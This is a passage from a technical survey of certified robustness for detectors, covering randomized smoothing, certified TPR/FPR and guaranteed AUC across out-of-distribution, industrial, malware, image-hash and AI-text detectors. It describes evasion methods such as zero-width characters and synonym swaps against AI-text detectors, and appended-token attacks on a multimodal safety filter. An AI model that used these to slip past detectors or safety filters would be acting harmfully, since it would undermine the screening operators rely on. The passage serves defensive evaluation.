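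With a vote share of 0.9, these radii are 1.28σ and 0.8λ. The theorem states that both hold at once, but each formula uses the whole margin of votes. A change of words just short of 1.28σ can reduce the vote share to almost one half, leaving almost no margin for reordering. A certified TPR based on these radii therefore holds against only one kind of change at a time.

### Counting again from stored votes

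An operator can compute the certified rates from the stored vote counts in three steps:

1. For each positive, convert the lower confidence bound on its vote share to z. If attackers can alter positives, subtract r/σ.
2. For each negative, convert the upper confidence bound to z. If attackers can alter negatives, add r/σ.
3. Count the positives and negatives that are now above the threshold.

Under Gaussian smoothing, a change of length r can shift z by at most r/σ. For byte deletion, the operator would instead shift the vote share itself by 1 − p_del^r.

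Suppose σ = 0.25, r = 0.25 and detector A uses its threshold for a 1% FPR, z = 0.826. A positive with 990 of 1,000 votes for an alarm has a lower bound of z = 1.98. Subtracting r/σ = 1 leaves 0.98, which is still above the threshold, so the positive counts towards the certified TPR. A negative with 450 of 1,000 votes for an alarm has an upper bound just below z = 0. The detector clears it if it is unaltered, but adding 1 takes the bound above the threshold, so the negative counts towards the certified FPR.

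The shifted scores also give the guaranteed AUC, a proven lower bound on the AUC under attack. The guaranteed AUC is the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher after the shift. Each pair relies on two confidence bounds, so with an error allowance of α per bound, on average at most 2α of the pairs are wrongly counted as safe, or 0.2% for α = 0.001.

Certified rates are proportions measured on a sample, so they need the same confidence intervals as ordinary rates. If 186 of 500 test attacks stay flagged at r = 0.25, the certified TPR is 37% and its Wilson interval runs from 33% to 42%.

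### Detector A at a radius of 0.25

Detector A starts from exact vote shares, so its certified rates follow directly from the normal curves. An attack of length 0.25 moves z by at most 1. At the 1% FPR threshold,

certified TPR = Φ(1.5 − 1 − 0.826) = Φ(−0.326) ≈ 37%,

certified FPR = 1 − Φ(0.826 + 1.5 − 1) = 1 − Φ(1.326) ≈ 9.2%.

The means of the two classes are 3 apart without an attack, 2 apart if the attacker moves one class and 1 apart if the attacker moves both. The guaranteed AUC is therefore Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921 when one class is attacked and Φ(1/√2) ≈ 0.760 when both are. Because F1 rises with TPR and falls with FPR, putting the certified rates into its formula gives a certified F1 at a stated prevalence.

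| Inputs the attacker alters | TPR | FPR | F1, balanced data | F1, 0.1% prevalence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.0% | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.983 |
| Positives | 37% | 1.0% | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.921 |
| Negatives | 75% | 9.2% | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.921 |
| Both | 37% | 9.2% | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.760 |

An attacker who alters only positives can halve the number of positives the detector catches while lowering AUC by just 0.06, because the attack barely reduces TPR at high FPRs. At an FPR of 50%, for example, TPR falls only from 99.9% to 97.7%. The damage is easier to see in the share of wrongly ordered pairs, which rises from 1.7% to 7.9%.

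AUC is also 0.921 whether the attacker alters positives or negatives, but the consequences for the operator are very different. If the attacker alters positives, the detector may catch only 37 of 100 attacks a day. If the attacker alters negatives, it still catches 75, but false alarms could rise from 999 a day to about 9,200.

Detector X has the same clean AUC as detector A but does much worse under attack. Its guaranteed AUC at r = 0.25 is 0.890 when the attacker alters positives, not far below detector A's 0.921. However, its certified TPR at a 1% FPR is only 3%, because its positives lie close together just above the threshold and a shift of 1 moves nearly all of them below it.

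A certified FPR of 9.2% is a bound for attackers who can alter every negative, which is rarely realistic. If they control a random 5% of the negatives, the FPR rises at most to 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 9.2% ≈ 1.4%. If they can choose that 5% from inputs already close to the threshold, all of those inputs could become false alarms, and the FPR could reach 6%.

An operator can also set the threshold by the certified FPR instead of the ordinary FPR. To keep the FPR at 1% even when attackers alter every negative by up to 0.25, detector A's threshold must rise by 1, to z = 1.826. TPR then falls to 37% on unaltered attacks, and certified TPR at the same radius falls to 9%. Because protecting against deliberate false alarms lowers TPR so much, an operator should do it only if the threat model includes them.

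### Attacked AUC and guaranteed AUC

For most neural networks, nobody can compute the worst-case AUC exactly, because that would mean finding the most damaging change to every input. Researchers therefore bracket it. They run attacks and compute the AUC from the altered scores, which gives the attacked AUC. They also compute a proven limit on how far each score can move, which gives the guaranteed AUC. Since an attacker can always choose to change nothing,

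guaranteed AUC ≤ worst-case AUC ≤ attacked AUC ≤ clean AUC,

provided the evaluator keeps the worst result for each input, including the unaltered one.

Suppose a positive scores 0.8 and a negative scores 0.3. The strongest known attack raises the negative to 0.6, but the proof only rules out scores above 0.9. The attacked AUC therefore counts this pair as correctly ordered, while the guaranteed AUC counts it as wrong. Which count is right depends on whether an undiscovered attack can raise the negative above 0.8.

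The worst case is taken separately for each input, starting from the original version of that input. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) point out in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* that if the attacker could instead replace every negative with the single highest-scoring one, almost any detector would have an AUC near zero.

The same paper shows how misleading an attacked AUC can be. ATOM, a method that trains a classifier against attacks, had near-perfect reported results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Meinke and colleagues tested a released ATOM model with better-adapted attacks and a limit of 0.01, about a third as large. On one pair of data sets, AUC fell from 0.643 to 0.002.

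### Out-of-distribution detection

Guaranteed AUC has been most common in research on out-of-distribution detection. A classifier trained on ten kinds of object will assign one of those ten labels even to a picture of something else. An out-of-distribution detector uses the classifier's confidence to recognise and reject such unfamiliar pictures. In the studies below, familiar pictures are the positives, and the attacker alters only unfamiliar ones, to raise the classifier's confidence in them. The studies' figures therefore correspond to the row for altered negatives in detector A's table.

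Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, bound the confidence with interval bound propagation. The method starts with the range of values that each pixel can take and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer. If inputs a and b both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that computes 2a − b must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The ranges at the last layer give an upper limit on the confidence. These ranges can be too wide because the method does not account for how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons both copy a, their difference is always zero, but the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.2.

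The training method GOOD lowers this upper limit for a large collection of unrelated pictures. GOOD100, the strictest version, does so for every picture. GOOD80 does so only for the easiest 80% of each batch and uses the ordinary confidence for the rest, because some of the supposedly unfamiliar pictures show familiar objects.

ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, combines an ordinary classifier with a small second network that estimates the probability q that a picture is familiar. With K classes, the combined confidence is

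q × (classifier's confidence) + (1 − q)/K.

Interval bounds apply only to q. Even if an attacker drives the classifier's own confidence to 1, the combined confidence can't exceed q_max + (1 − q_max)/K, where q_max is the upper bound on q. With ten classes and q_max = 0.2, the combined confidence is at most 0.28.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) introduces DISTRO, which adds a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and keeps ProoD's second network. The table compares the three methods. Its change limits are measured in the l-infinity norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

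| Method | Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar pictures | Change limit | Clean AUC | Attacked AUC | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD100 | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| GOOD100 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| GOOD100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
| GOOD80 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
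| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | 0.01 | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| ProoD | Animals from ImageNet | Flowers | 0.01 | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | Average of several sets | 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| DISTRO | CIFAR-10 | Average of several sets | 0.01 | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |

The studies trained on different collections of unfamiliar pictures, so small differences between rows from different papers mean little. The gap between attacked and guaranteed AUC is more informative. For ProoD on individual sets, the gap is under 0.01 in these rows, so the worst-case AUC is known almost exactly, and a better attack or proof would change little. For letters against digits, the worst-case AUC could be anywhere between 0.033 and 0.538.

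ProoD's main advantage over GOOD is on unaltered pictures. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD80 on the same data as ProoD, the two had nearly the same guaranteed AUC on CIFAR-100, with 0.471 for GOOD80 and 0.461 for ProoD. But GOOD80's clean AUC was only 0.767, compared with 0.898 for ProoD, and it labelled 87% of familiar pictures correctly, compared with ProoD's 95%.

ProoD's guaranteed AUCs are weaker than they may look. A detector that gave every picture a fresh random score would have a guaranteed AUC of 0.5, since no change to the picture affects the draw, while ProoD's against CIFAR-100 is 0.461. The paper calls ProoD's guaranteed AUCs non-trivial because ordinary detectors have a guaranteed AUC of zero. A guaranteed AUC is useful only alongside the clean AUC, which is also 0.5 for the random detector and shows that it does no better than chance.

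ProoD's guaranteed error rate at a threshold is worse than its guaranteed AUC suggests. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, Meinke and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. ProoD then wrongly accepted 48%, 9%, 0% and 0% of the unaltered pictures in four unfamiliar sets. The guaranteed FPR was 99.9% or more on all four, although the guaranteed AUCs ranged from 0.382 to 0.583. Actual attacks raised the FPR to between 98.7% and 100%, so the bounds are nearly tight. The proven limits on ProoD's confidence in unfamiliar pictures are below its confidence in many familiar ones, which is enough for a middling AUC, but they are almost all above the threshold.

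### What DISTRO's figures establish

DISTRO raises the attacked AUC from 0.642 to 0.832 but leaves the guaranteed AUC at about 0.6. The bound already allows for the classifier's own confidence reaching 1, so a denoiser in front of the classifier can't improve the guarantee. Some of the gain in attacked AUC may be real, but some may arise because the denoiser adds random noise, which, as Franco and colleagues acknowledge, makes standard attacks much less effective.

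The paper also reports a guaranteed AUC of 0.890 for l2 changes, and this figure isn't a guarantee of the same kind. For an input with smoothed confidence p above one half, the method uses the score

√(2/π) Φ⁻¹(p) + p,

which is an upper limit on the confidence within that input's own certified radius. The radius differs from input to input and can be arbitrarily small. Franco and colleagues apply the formula to familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike and give a score of 0 to every input with p at or below one half.

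A familiar picture with p = 0.99 scores 2.85, above the maximum possible confidence of 1, while an unfamiliar picture with p = 0.5 scores 0, even though an attacker might raise its confidence. The formula rises with p, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the smoothed confidence, except for ties at 0. The figure therefore measures how well the smoothed detector separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures when neither has been altered. A guaranteed AUC would require fixing one radius r and raising z by r/σ for every unfamiliar picture, while keeping z unchanged for familiar ones.

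Readers can quickly check published tables using the order of the bounds, because a valid lower bound on AUC cannot exceed the AUC under an actual attack. In a second comparison in the same paper, an ATOM model has a guaranteed AUC of 0.976 and an attacked AUC of 0.628 under the same l-infinity limit, so at least one of these values must be wrong.

### Certified AUC for industrial inspection

Anomaly detectors in factories look for defects in photographs of products. In *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model*, Cao, Lin and Chen (2024) train a diffusion model, a network that removes noise from images, only on photographs of flawless products. Their detector, AdvRAD, adds noise to a photograph, reconstructs it with the model and uses the reconstruction error as the score. The reconstruction tends to leave out scratches and stains, so defective products have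 larger errors.

To certify the detector, they choose a threshold h on the score, treat each noisy copy as a vote for "defective" or "normal", and compute a radius from the majority. The radius depends heavily on h, and a bad choice would make a good detector look poor, so they distrust certified accuracy at a single threshold. They compute a certified TPR and a certified FPR at every candidate threshold and call the area under the resulting curve the certified AUC.

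The best-known result is a certified AUC of 0.982 at an l2 radius of 0.2. It applies to one of the four product categories they certified:

| Category | σ | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
| Wood | 0.25 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.792 | 0.667 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.124 |
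| Bottle | 0.125 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0 |

Noise with σ = 0.25 hides many of the defects in bottles, so the detector separates defective bottles from normal ones poorly even without an attack. With σ = 0.125, it does well up to a radius of 0.1, but its certified AUC at 0.2 is zero, probably because 0.2 is above the radius ceiling. A radius of 0.2 is 1.6σ, and a ceiling below 1.6σ would mean about 120 or fewer noisy copies per picture if α was 0.001.

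The theorem gives certified radii for both normal and defective products. Cao and colleagues interpret their result as a two-sided guarantee that no change within the radius can push AUC below 0.982. This holds only if the certified FPR counts every normal product that is not certified to be classified as normal throughout that radius. They state only that the certified rates are computed from the verdicts and their radii. If they counted only the normal products that are certain to stay flagged, the FPR would fall as the radius grew, and the resulting AUC would no longer be a lower bound.

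A separate flaw in the theorem is that it uses the share of noisy copies scoring above h to conclude that their average score stays above h. If 60% of the copies score 0.6 and the rest score 0, most are above a threshold of 0.5, but the average is 0.36. The radius is valid for a majority vote, or equivalently for the median score, so the detector should use one of these for its verdicts. When the scores of the noisy copies are roughly symmetric, the mean and median are close, so the practical difference is probably small.

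Their empirical attacks are also two-sided, lowering the scores of defective products and raising those of normal ones. With an l-infinity limit of 2/255, the average AUCs of five leading detectors on a standard collection of 15 categories fell from between 0.85 and 0.99 to at most 0.02, while AdvRAD's fell from 0.939 to 0.811. On a second collection, AdvRAD's AUC under attack was 0.813, but an attack that averaged over the detector's random noise lowered it to 0.739, so the first figure was too optimistic.

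### When researchers attack only machine-written text

Researchers usually test detectors of AI-generated text by altering machine-written text and comparing it with untouched human writing. But people also run their own text through grammar checkers or paste it from pages with unusual formatting. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) applied the same edits to human and machine-written text. They tested nine detectors on two large collections of text. They used half of the unaltered human documents to set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them, and kept the other half for testing.

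The detectors in the table include Binoculars, which compares the predictions of two language models, and a simple one that measures the probability a language model assigns to the text. Zero-width characters are invisible on the page but change the detector's input.

| Detector and edit | Clean AUC | AUC, only machine text edited | AUC, both edited | Edited machine text flagged | Edited human text flagged |
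|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text probability, zero-width characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 95% | 98% |
| Binoculars, zero-width characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 80% | 62% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 68% | 14% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 30% | 0% |
| Text probability, synonyms | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 9% | 0% |

The text-probability detector flags nearly every document that contains zero-width characters, whoever wrote it, so it seems almost perfect in the one-sided test, where only one class is edited. Across both collections, 39 of 162 combinations of detector and edit had a higher AUC in the one-sided test than on clean text, 31 of them significantly. None had a significant gain when both classes were edited. An attack that raises AUC can't be the worst case, because the attacker would have done better to leave the text unedited.

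A detector that performs better on clean text isn't necessarily safer. Shill and Nandi ran Fast-DetectGPT with two language models. The stronger version raised clean AUC from 0.828 to 0.854, but it flagged 99.9% of human documents containing zero-width characters, while the weaker version flagged 2%.

AUC and TPR can diverge in practice, as they did in theory for detector A. Paraphrasing raised the one-sided AUC of five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine-written texts at the 1% threshold. For Binoculars, AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.935 while TPR fell from 74% to 68%.

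Editing both human and machine text doesn't always give a more pessimistic result than editing only the machine text. Replacing words with synonyms makes both kinds of text look more human, so Binoculars has an AUC of 0.80 when both are edited but only 0.67 when just the machine text is edited. If the threat is a student disguising generated text while honest students submit their work unaltered, 0.67 is the relevant figure. Applying the same edit to both classes also differs from the two-sided worst case for detector A, in which each class moves towards error. An attacker who wanted false accusations would use zero-width characters, and one who wanted to evade detection would use synonyms. At the same threshold, the text-probability detector flags 98% of human documents edited with zero-width characters and 9% of machine documents edited with synonyms.

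These results come from particular edits, so 98% is a lower bound on the worst-case FPR, whereas a certified FPR is an upper bound. The operator can remove some edits before scoring. Stripping zero-width characters brought the text-probability detector's false-alarm rate on documents containing them from 98.5% back to 1.0%. Synonym substitutions can't be undone this way because the original words are gone.

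## Checking whether the radius covers real attacks

Certified TPR and FPR hold for attacks up to a stated radius r. They help an operator only if real attacks are no larger than r, so the operator needs to know the size of those attacks in the same units as r.

### From one norm to another

Published attacks often limit the l-infinity size of the change, while Gaussian smoothing certifies an l2 radius. An attacker who changes each of d values by e makes an l2 change of e√d, so an l2 radius R covers all l-infinity attacks only up to size R/√d.

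A 224 × 224 colour picture, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. If the values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of 0.5/388 ≈ 0.0013 to every value, which is about a third of one level on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Picture files usually store whole levels, so in practice the guarantee covers one-level changes to about 16,000 values, or 11% of them.

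| Picture | Number of values | Levels per value covered by an l2 radius of 0.5 | l2 radius needed to cover 8 levels per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 4.6 | 0.88 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 2.3 | 1.74 |
| 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 0.33 | 12.2 |
| 512 × 512, colour | 786,432 | 0.14 | 27.8 |

Smoothing can hardly certify the large-picture radii in the last column. Under majority voting, the certified radius is 3.81σ when all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, so a radius of 12.2 would require noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range.

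Cullen and colleagues give a general rule. The l_p norm of a change is (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p), and a certificate of radius r in that norm covers l_q attacks up to

min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p)) × r.

An l2 certificate of size e covers every l-infinity change up to e/√d. Here d counts only the values that an attacker can change, which is why Li's intrusion-detection study used the 25 features under the sender's control. An l-infinity certificate of size e also covers every l2 change up to e.

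### Perceptual hashes: a radius of 0.3 against attacks of 40

Sun and colleagues report the radius of their picture-matching defence and the attacks on it in the same units, so the two can be compared directly. Their system adds noise with σ = 0.10 to both the stored reference picture and the uploaded query, compares the two hashes, and takes a majority vote over 5,000 such comparisons. It also slightly changes each reference picture before publication, a step called hardening, so that later copies match it more reliably.

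The certificate guarantees that if a query matches its reference, no change to the query within the radius can turn the match into a non-match. The published radii don't cover false matches, in which someone alters an unrelated picture until it matches. The theorem applies to the reference and query joined into one list of numbers, but the attacker changes only the query, so the total change is the same length as the change to the query. An attacker who could change both pictures by r would make a total change of √2 × r, which would reduce the guarantee from 0.30 to 0.21 for each picture.

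The mean radius was 0.2993 for seven of the eight hashes and 0.2987 for the other. The noise level and number of copies cap the radius at 0.2993, so the figure reflects these settings rather than the hashes. C-PDQ reached the cap even though it matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test.

The pictures are 512 × 512 pixels, so a radius of 0.2993 allows a change of less than a tenth of a brightness level per value. Rounding a picture's values to whole levels already changes it by about 1.0 in l2. The attacks in the study had l2 limits of 40, 90 and 180, and the smallest corresponds to about 12 levels per value. The table gives the success rate of attackers with full knowledge, averaged over the eight hashes.

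| Attack limit | Multiple of the certified radius | No defence | Smoothing only | Smoothing and hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 134 | 96% | 26% | 0.1% |
| 90 | 301 | 99.9% | 45% | 5% |
| 180 | 601 | 100% | 61% | 31% |

Smoothing evidently helps far beyond the distance it can certify, and hardening helps more. But these figures are not certified, and better attacks could change them. Some hashes are also weaker than the averages suggest. At a limit of 180, attacks on the fully defended SimDINO hash succeeded 98% of the time.

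Someone who wants to re-upload a banned picture can also crop it. For one hash, SSCD, the mildest crop made 2% of matches fail without the defence and 79% with it, even though the defence had certified every match. A detector with a larger certified radius can therefore protect less well against a common kind of tampering.

### Inputs of different lengths

For files and texts, the radius is a number of edits, and its meaning depends on the length of the input. The median radius in the RS-Del study was 137 bytes, which is 1.4% of a 10-kilobyte file but 0.014% of a one-megabyte file. Published attacks in that study changed between 17 bytes and 2.1 MB.

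The attack determines whether the number of edits or the percentage of the input edited matters. An attacker who appends a fixed block of bytes makes the same number of edits to any file, so the operator should compare counts. Paraphrasing changes more words in a longer text, so a percentage is more informative. If altered copies of the test inputs are available, the operator can check more directly by measuring the distance between each original and its altered copy and counting how often the original's radius exceeds that distance.

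Smoothing over tokens usually gives a radius measured as a number of changed tokens. Delattre and colleagues pad every prompt to a common length, so their guarantee depends on the number of changed tokens, not on the length of the original prompt. A radius of three tokens is 15% of a 20-token prompt and 0.3% of a 1,000-token prompt, but it does not cover an attack that appends 20 tokens to either one.

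### Changing text and picture together

Delattre and colleagues certify a safety filter that reads a picture and a text together. The text "Look how many people love you" is harmless by itself but can be an insult beside certain pictures. An attacker can alter both the text and the picture, and separate certificates for each don't guarantee robustness to combined changes, because each certificate uses the whole margin of votes. The watermark detector's two radii have the same limitation.

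Their theorem applies the worst-case argument for Gaussian noise to both changes at once. If the text noise masks each token with probability β, the result has a simple form. After d token substitutions and a picture change of length ε, the vote share p is still at least

β^d × Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − ε/σ ), where q = (p − 1 + β^d) / β^d.

The factor β^d is the chance that the noise masks all the changed tokens, and q is the lowest possible vote share among those copies. With p = 0.95, β = 0.25, σ = 1 and a vote threshold of 0.000046, the guarantees are:

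| Tokens changed | Certified picture radius |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.56 |
| 1 | 4.40 |
| 2 | 2.34 |
| 3 | none |

Separate certificates would give a radius of two tokens for the text and 5.56 for the picture. But if an attacker changes two tokens, the guaranteed radius for the picture is less than half of 5.56.

In the main experiment, Delattre and colleagues replaced tokens at random instead of masking them, and allowed the attacker only to append text. They collected 400 examples in which the filter judged the text and picture safe separately but unsafe together. They averaged over 100 of these for which at least one method gave a useful certificate, so the averages overstate the protection of a typical example. The joint certificate had a mean picture radius of 3.76 with one appended token, compared with 3.99 for pictures alone. Its mean text budget was 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for text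 alone.

On a 224 × 224 picture, a radius of 3.76 would cover a change of about two and a half brightness levels in every value. Most of this radius comes from the vote threshold of 0.000046, which Delattre and colleagues took from the language-model study by Chen and colleagues. At σ = 1, this threshold adds 3.91 to the radius that a majority vote would give, so the average radius of 3.99 for pictures alone would be only 0.08 under a majority vote. An operator would need to know the false-positive rate at this threshold before relying on these radii.

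When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the mean joint budget fell to 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words is often enough to switch the filter's decision between safe and unsafe.

### A malware radius that does not fit its noise

A stated radius may also rest on a formula that doesn't apply. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) describe each Windows program by 2,381 features, such as byte frequencies and header fields, and sort these into groups of about 50. They make 50 copies of each program's features. In each copy, they set a random 20% of the groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. They then compute a radius with Cohen and colleagues' formula, σΦ⁻¹(p_low).

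That formula requires Gaussian noise on every feature in every copy. Here, each feature keeps its exact value in 72% of the copies, so a detector can react to an arbitrarily small change in it. Suppose the base detector flags a copy if one feature is at least 0.5 or exactly zero, and a malicious file has the value 0.5. About 96% of copies vote for an alarm. With 48 of 50 votes and σ = 0.3, the method would give a radius of about 0.23. But if the attacker lowers the feature by 0.001, to 0.499, the 72% of copies that keep the exact value stop voting for an alarm, the vote share falls to 24%, and the file passes.

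The study's detector is built from decision trees, which split on such cut-offs, although this example doesn't prove that the detector fails so easily. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) distinguishes a sound radius, within which the decision provably never changes, from the candidate radius that a program computes. The malware figures are candidate radii with no proof that they are sound. Giri and colleagues also search for the largest workable σ for each file, but the theorem requires one σ fixed in advance.

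Even a valid radius would be hard to interpret, because it measures distance between feature lists, not between files. With σ = 0.3 and 50 copies, the largest possible radius is about 0.30. If one feature is a plain count, adding a single item changes it by 1 and takes the file outside the radius. Giri and colleagues report that the feature lists of most altered files had a cosine similarity above 99% to those of the originals, but cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists and doesn't give the l2 distance between them.

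The attack tests add little evidence that the radius covers real attacks. Using a tool to rewrite the malware's code without changing its behaviour barely affected detection. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. A clear gap appeared only when the researchers also corrupted some of the feature groups at random. With 10% of the groups corrupted, the unprotected detector caught 94.77% and the smoothed one 99.86%. With 40% corrupted, they caught 84.14% and 99.60%. The smoothed detector had trained on similar corruption, so this result shows that it resists random damage but doesn't show that it resists an attacker who chooses the worst change.

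### The case that certificates do not yet provide security

Cullen and colleagues argue that researchers present certificates as a stronger protection against attacks than they are. Their first theorem formalises the point that an altered input can also have a certificate, so a certificate doesn't show that the input is unaltered. *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) demonstrated this with large changes to pictures, which produced wrong labels with convincing certificates. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certified radius around an altered picture to measure the strength of the attack.

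Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, citing *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) for such attacks. A certificate rules out successful attacks within a region around the input, so an attacker who sees it can start searching outside that region. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Restricting access helps less against an attacker who has the model and can compute the certificates themselves.

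Their remaining concern is how people use the results. An operator who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other defences, even though the attacker can choose a different norm or rotate the picture. They make several recommendations:

- Treat a certificate as one signal in a wider risk assessment that includes other screening and human review.
- Report computing time, memory and how well the work can run in parallel, so that users can compare methods.
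- Test on data from real applications and explain what a radius means there. A radius of 2 might contain every other input in one data set and none in another.
- Design certificates for the changes that attackers actually make.
- Develop shared, open and carefully checked code, as researchers in data privacy have done.

The paper contains no new experiments, and its first theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a certificate. Its claim that certificates make operators complacent is plausible, but the paper includes no study of operators to support it.

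Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that a partial improvement is still an improvement. Unlike a test result, a certificate covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It can also help with an input of unknown origin. Suppose a detector clears a file with a valid radius of 0.5. If an attacker made that file by changing another one by less than 0.5, the detector would have cleared the original too, so the change didn't cause the verdict. The operator still doesn't know whether the verdict is correct or whether the attacker made a larger change.

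The picture-matching results suggest that smoothing can also stop attacks far outside the radius, but the settings with the largest radii may not be the best at this. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) tested smoothing against attackers who can only query the classifier. The settings that gave high certified robustness differed greatly from those that defeated such attacks while preserving accuracy. An operator should therefore use attack tests as well as the radius to choose the noise level.

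### When a larger radius guarantees errors

A certificate is desirable only if every input within the radius belongs to the same class. If a small edit changes the input's true class, giving both versions the same decision means getting at least one of them wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) call this failure excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

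*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the limit with an artificial task. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. Every inner point is 0.3 away from the nearest outer point, so a classifier that labels an inner point correctly with a certified radius above 0.3 must mislabel that outer point. More generally, if a detector correctly classifies a positive and a negative that are a distance D apart, their certified radii can't add up to more than D.

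Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They used a published classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 87% against l-infinity changes of up to 0.4, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They altered digits within that limit to look like other digits, for example by moving a picture towards the nearest one with a different label. Forty people then labelled the results.

| Pictures | People agreed on a new label | Classifier agreed with people |
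|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by a program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier gave 96% of the program's pictures their original label, as expected from its certificates. The proof was correct, but the original label was no longer right for many of the pictures. Classifiers trained to resist larger changes agreed with people less often on such pictures, and an undefended classifier did better than all the robust ones.

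The same conflict arises in photographs. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using an l2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry using a change of 22, while random noise of the same l2 size was imperceptible. On a 224 × 224 picture, covering a change of 16 brightness levels in every value requires an l2 radius of 24.3. A goldfinch detector with that radius would have to keep reporting a goldfinch after the pineapple had replaced it.

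Adjusting the radius can't fully solve this, because l2 distance doesn't match what people see. A radius large enough to include harmless noise also includes real changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches the true classes is as hard as classifying the inputs perfectly. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) shows that when classes overlap, requiring a constant decision around each input raises the lowest achievable error above the minimum caused by the overlap alone.

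An operator can look for the problem by measuring the distance from each test positive to the nearest real negative. If a correctly flagged positive's certified radius exceeds that distance, the detector must also flag the negative. Ordinary test sets contain few negatives that closely resemble positives, so the operator should add some by hand, such as a malicious program with its harmful code removed, or a dangerous request with one word changed to make it harmless.

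If such near misses fall inside the radius, restricting which changes are permitted can work better than shrinking the radius. The safety-filter certificates for appended text do this by leaving the original request intact and adding noise only to the text after it.

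## Comparing two robust detectors

A fair comparison keeps the test conditions the same for both detectors and looks at their certified TPR at the attack size that matters. It takes six steps:

1. State the threat model and the radii of interest, and run both detectors on the same test inputs.
2. Set each detector's threshold separately, on the same calibration negatives, so that both have the same FPR.
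3. Certify both with the same number of copies N and the same error allowance α, and state each detector's σ.
4. Plot certified TPR against the radius at that FPR. If attackers can also alter negatives, plot certified FPR too.
5. Add AUC, F1 with its prevalence, and the median radius with its ceiling as supporting figures.
6. Give an interval for each important difference, using the paired results.

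In the RS-Del study, Huang and colleagues took the second step by adjusting every malware detector to an FPR of 0.5%. The detectors being compared need the same N and α, which are settings of the measurement, but they can have different noise levels σ, because σ is part of a detector's design.

Even when N, α and σ are matched, training can favour one detector. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* reports a 72-point lead over ordinary noise, but the model had trained only on the new kind of noise. Against a model trained on ordinary noise, the lead was 19 points. With the same change of baseline on HIKARI-2021, ordinary noise did better than the new method for LLaMA3, at 99% versus 82%.

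### Detectors A and B

Detector B is also invented and has σ = 0.5, twice detector A's noise. Its z values have variance 1 in each class, with a mean of −1.2 on negatives and +1.2 on positives. It separates the classes less well than detector A. In the table, the ceilings assume 1,000 copies and α = 0.001, and all other figures use exact vote shares.

| Threshold | Figure | Detector A (σ = 0.25) | Detector B (σ = 0.5) |
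|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | FPR | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Majority vote | TPR | 93% | 88% |
| Majority vote | Median radius on positives (ceiling) | 0.375 (0.62) | 0.60 (1.23) |
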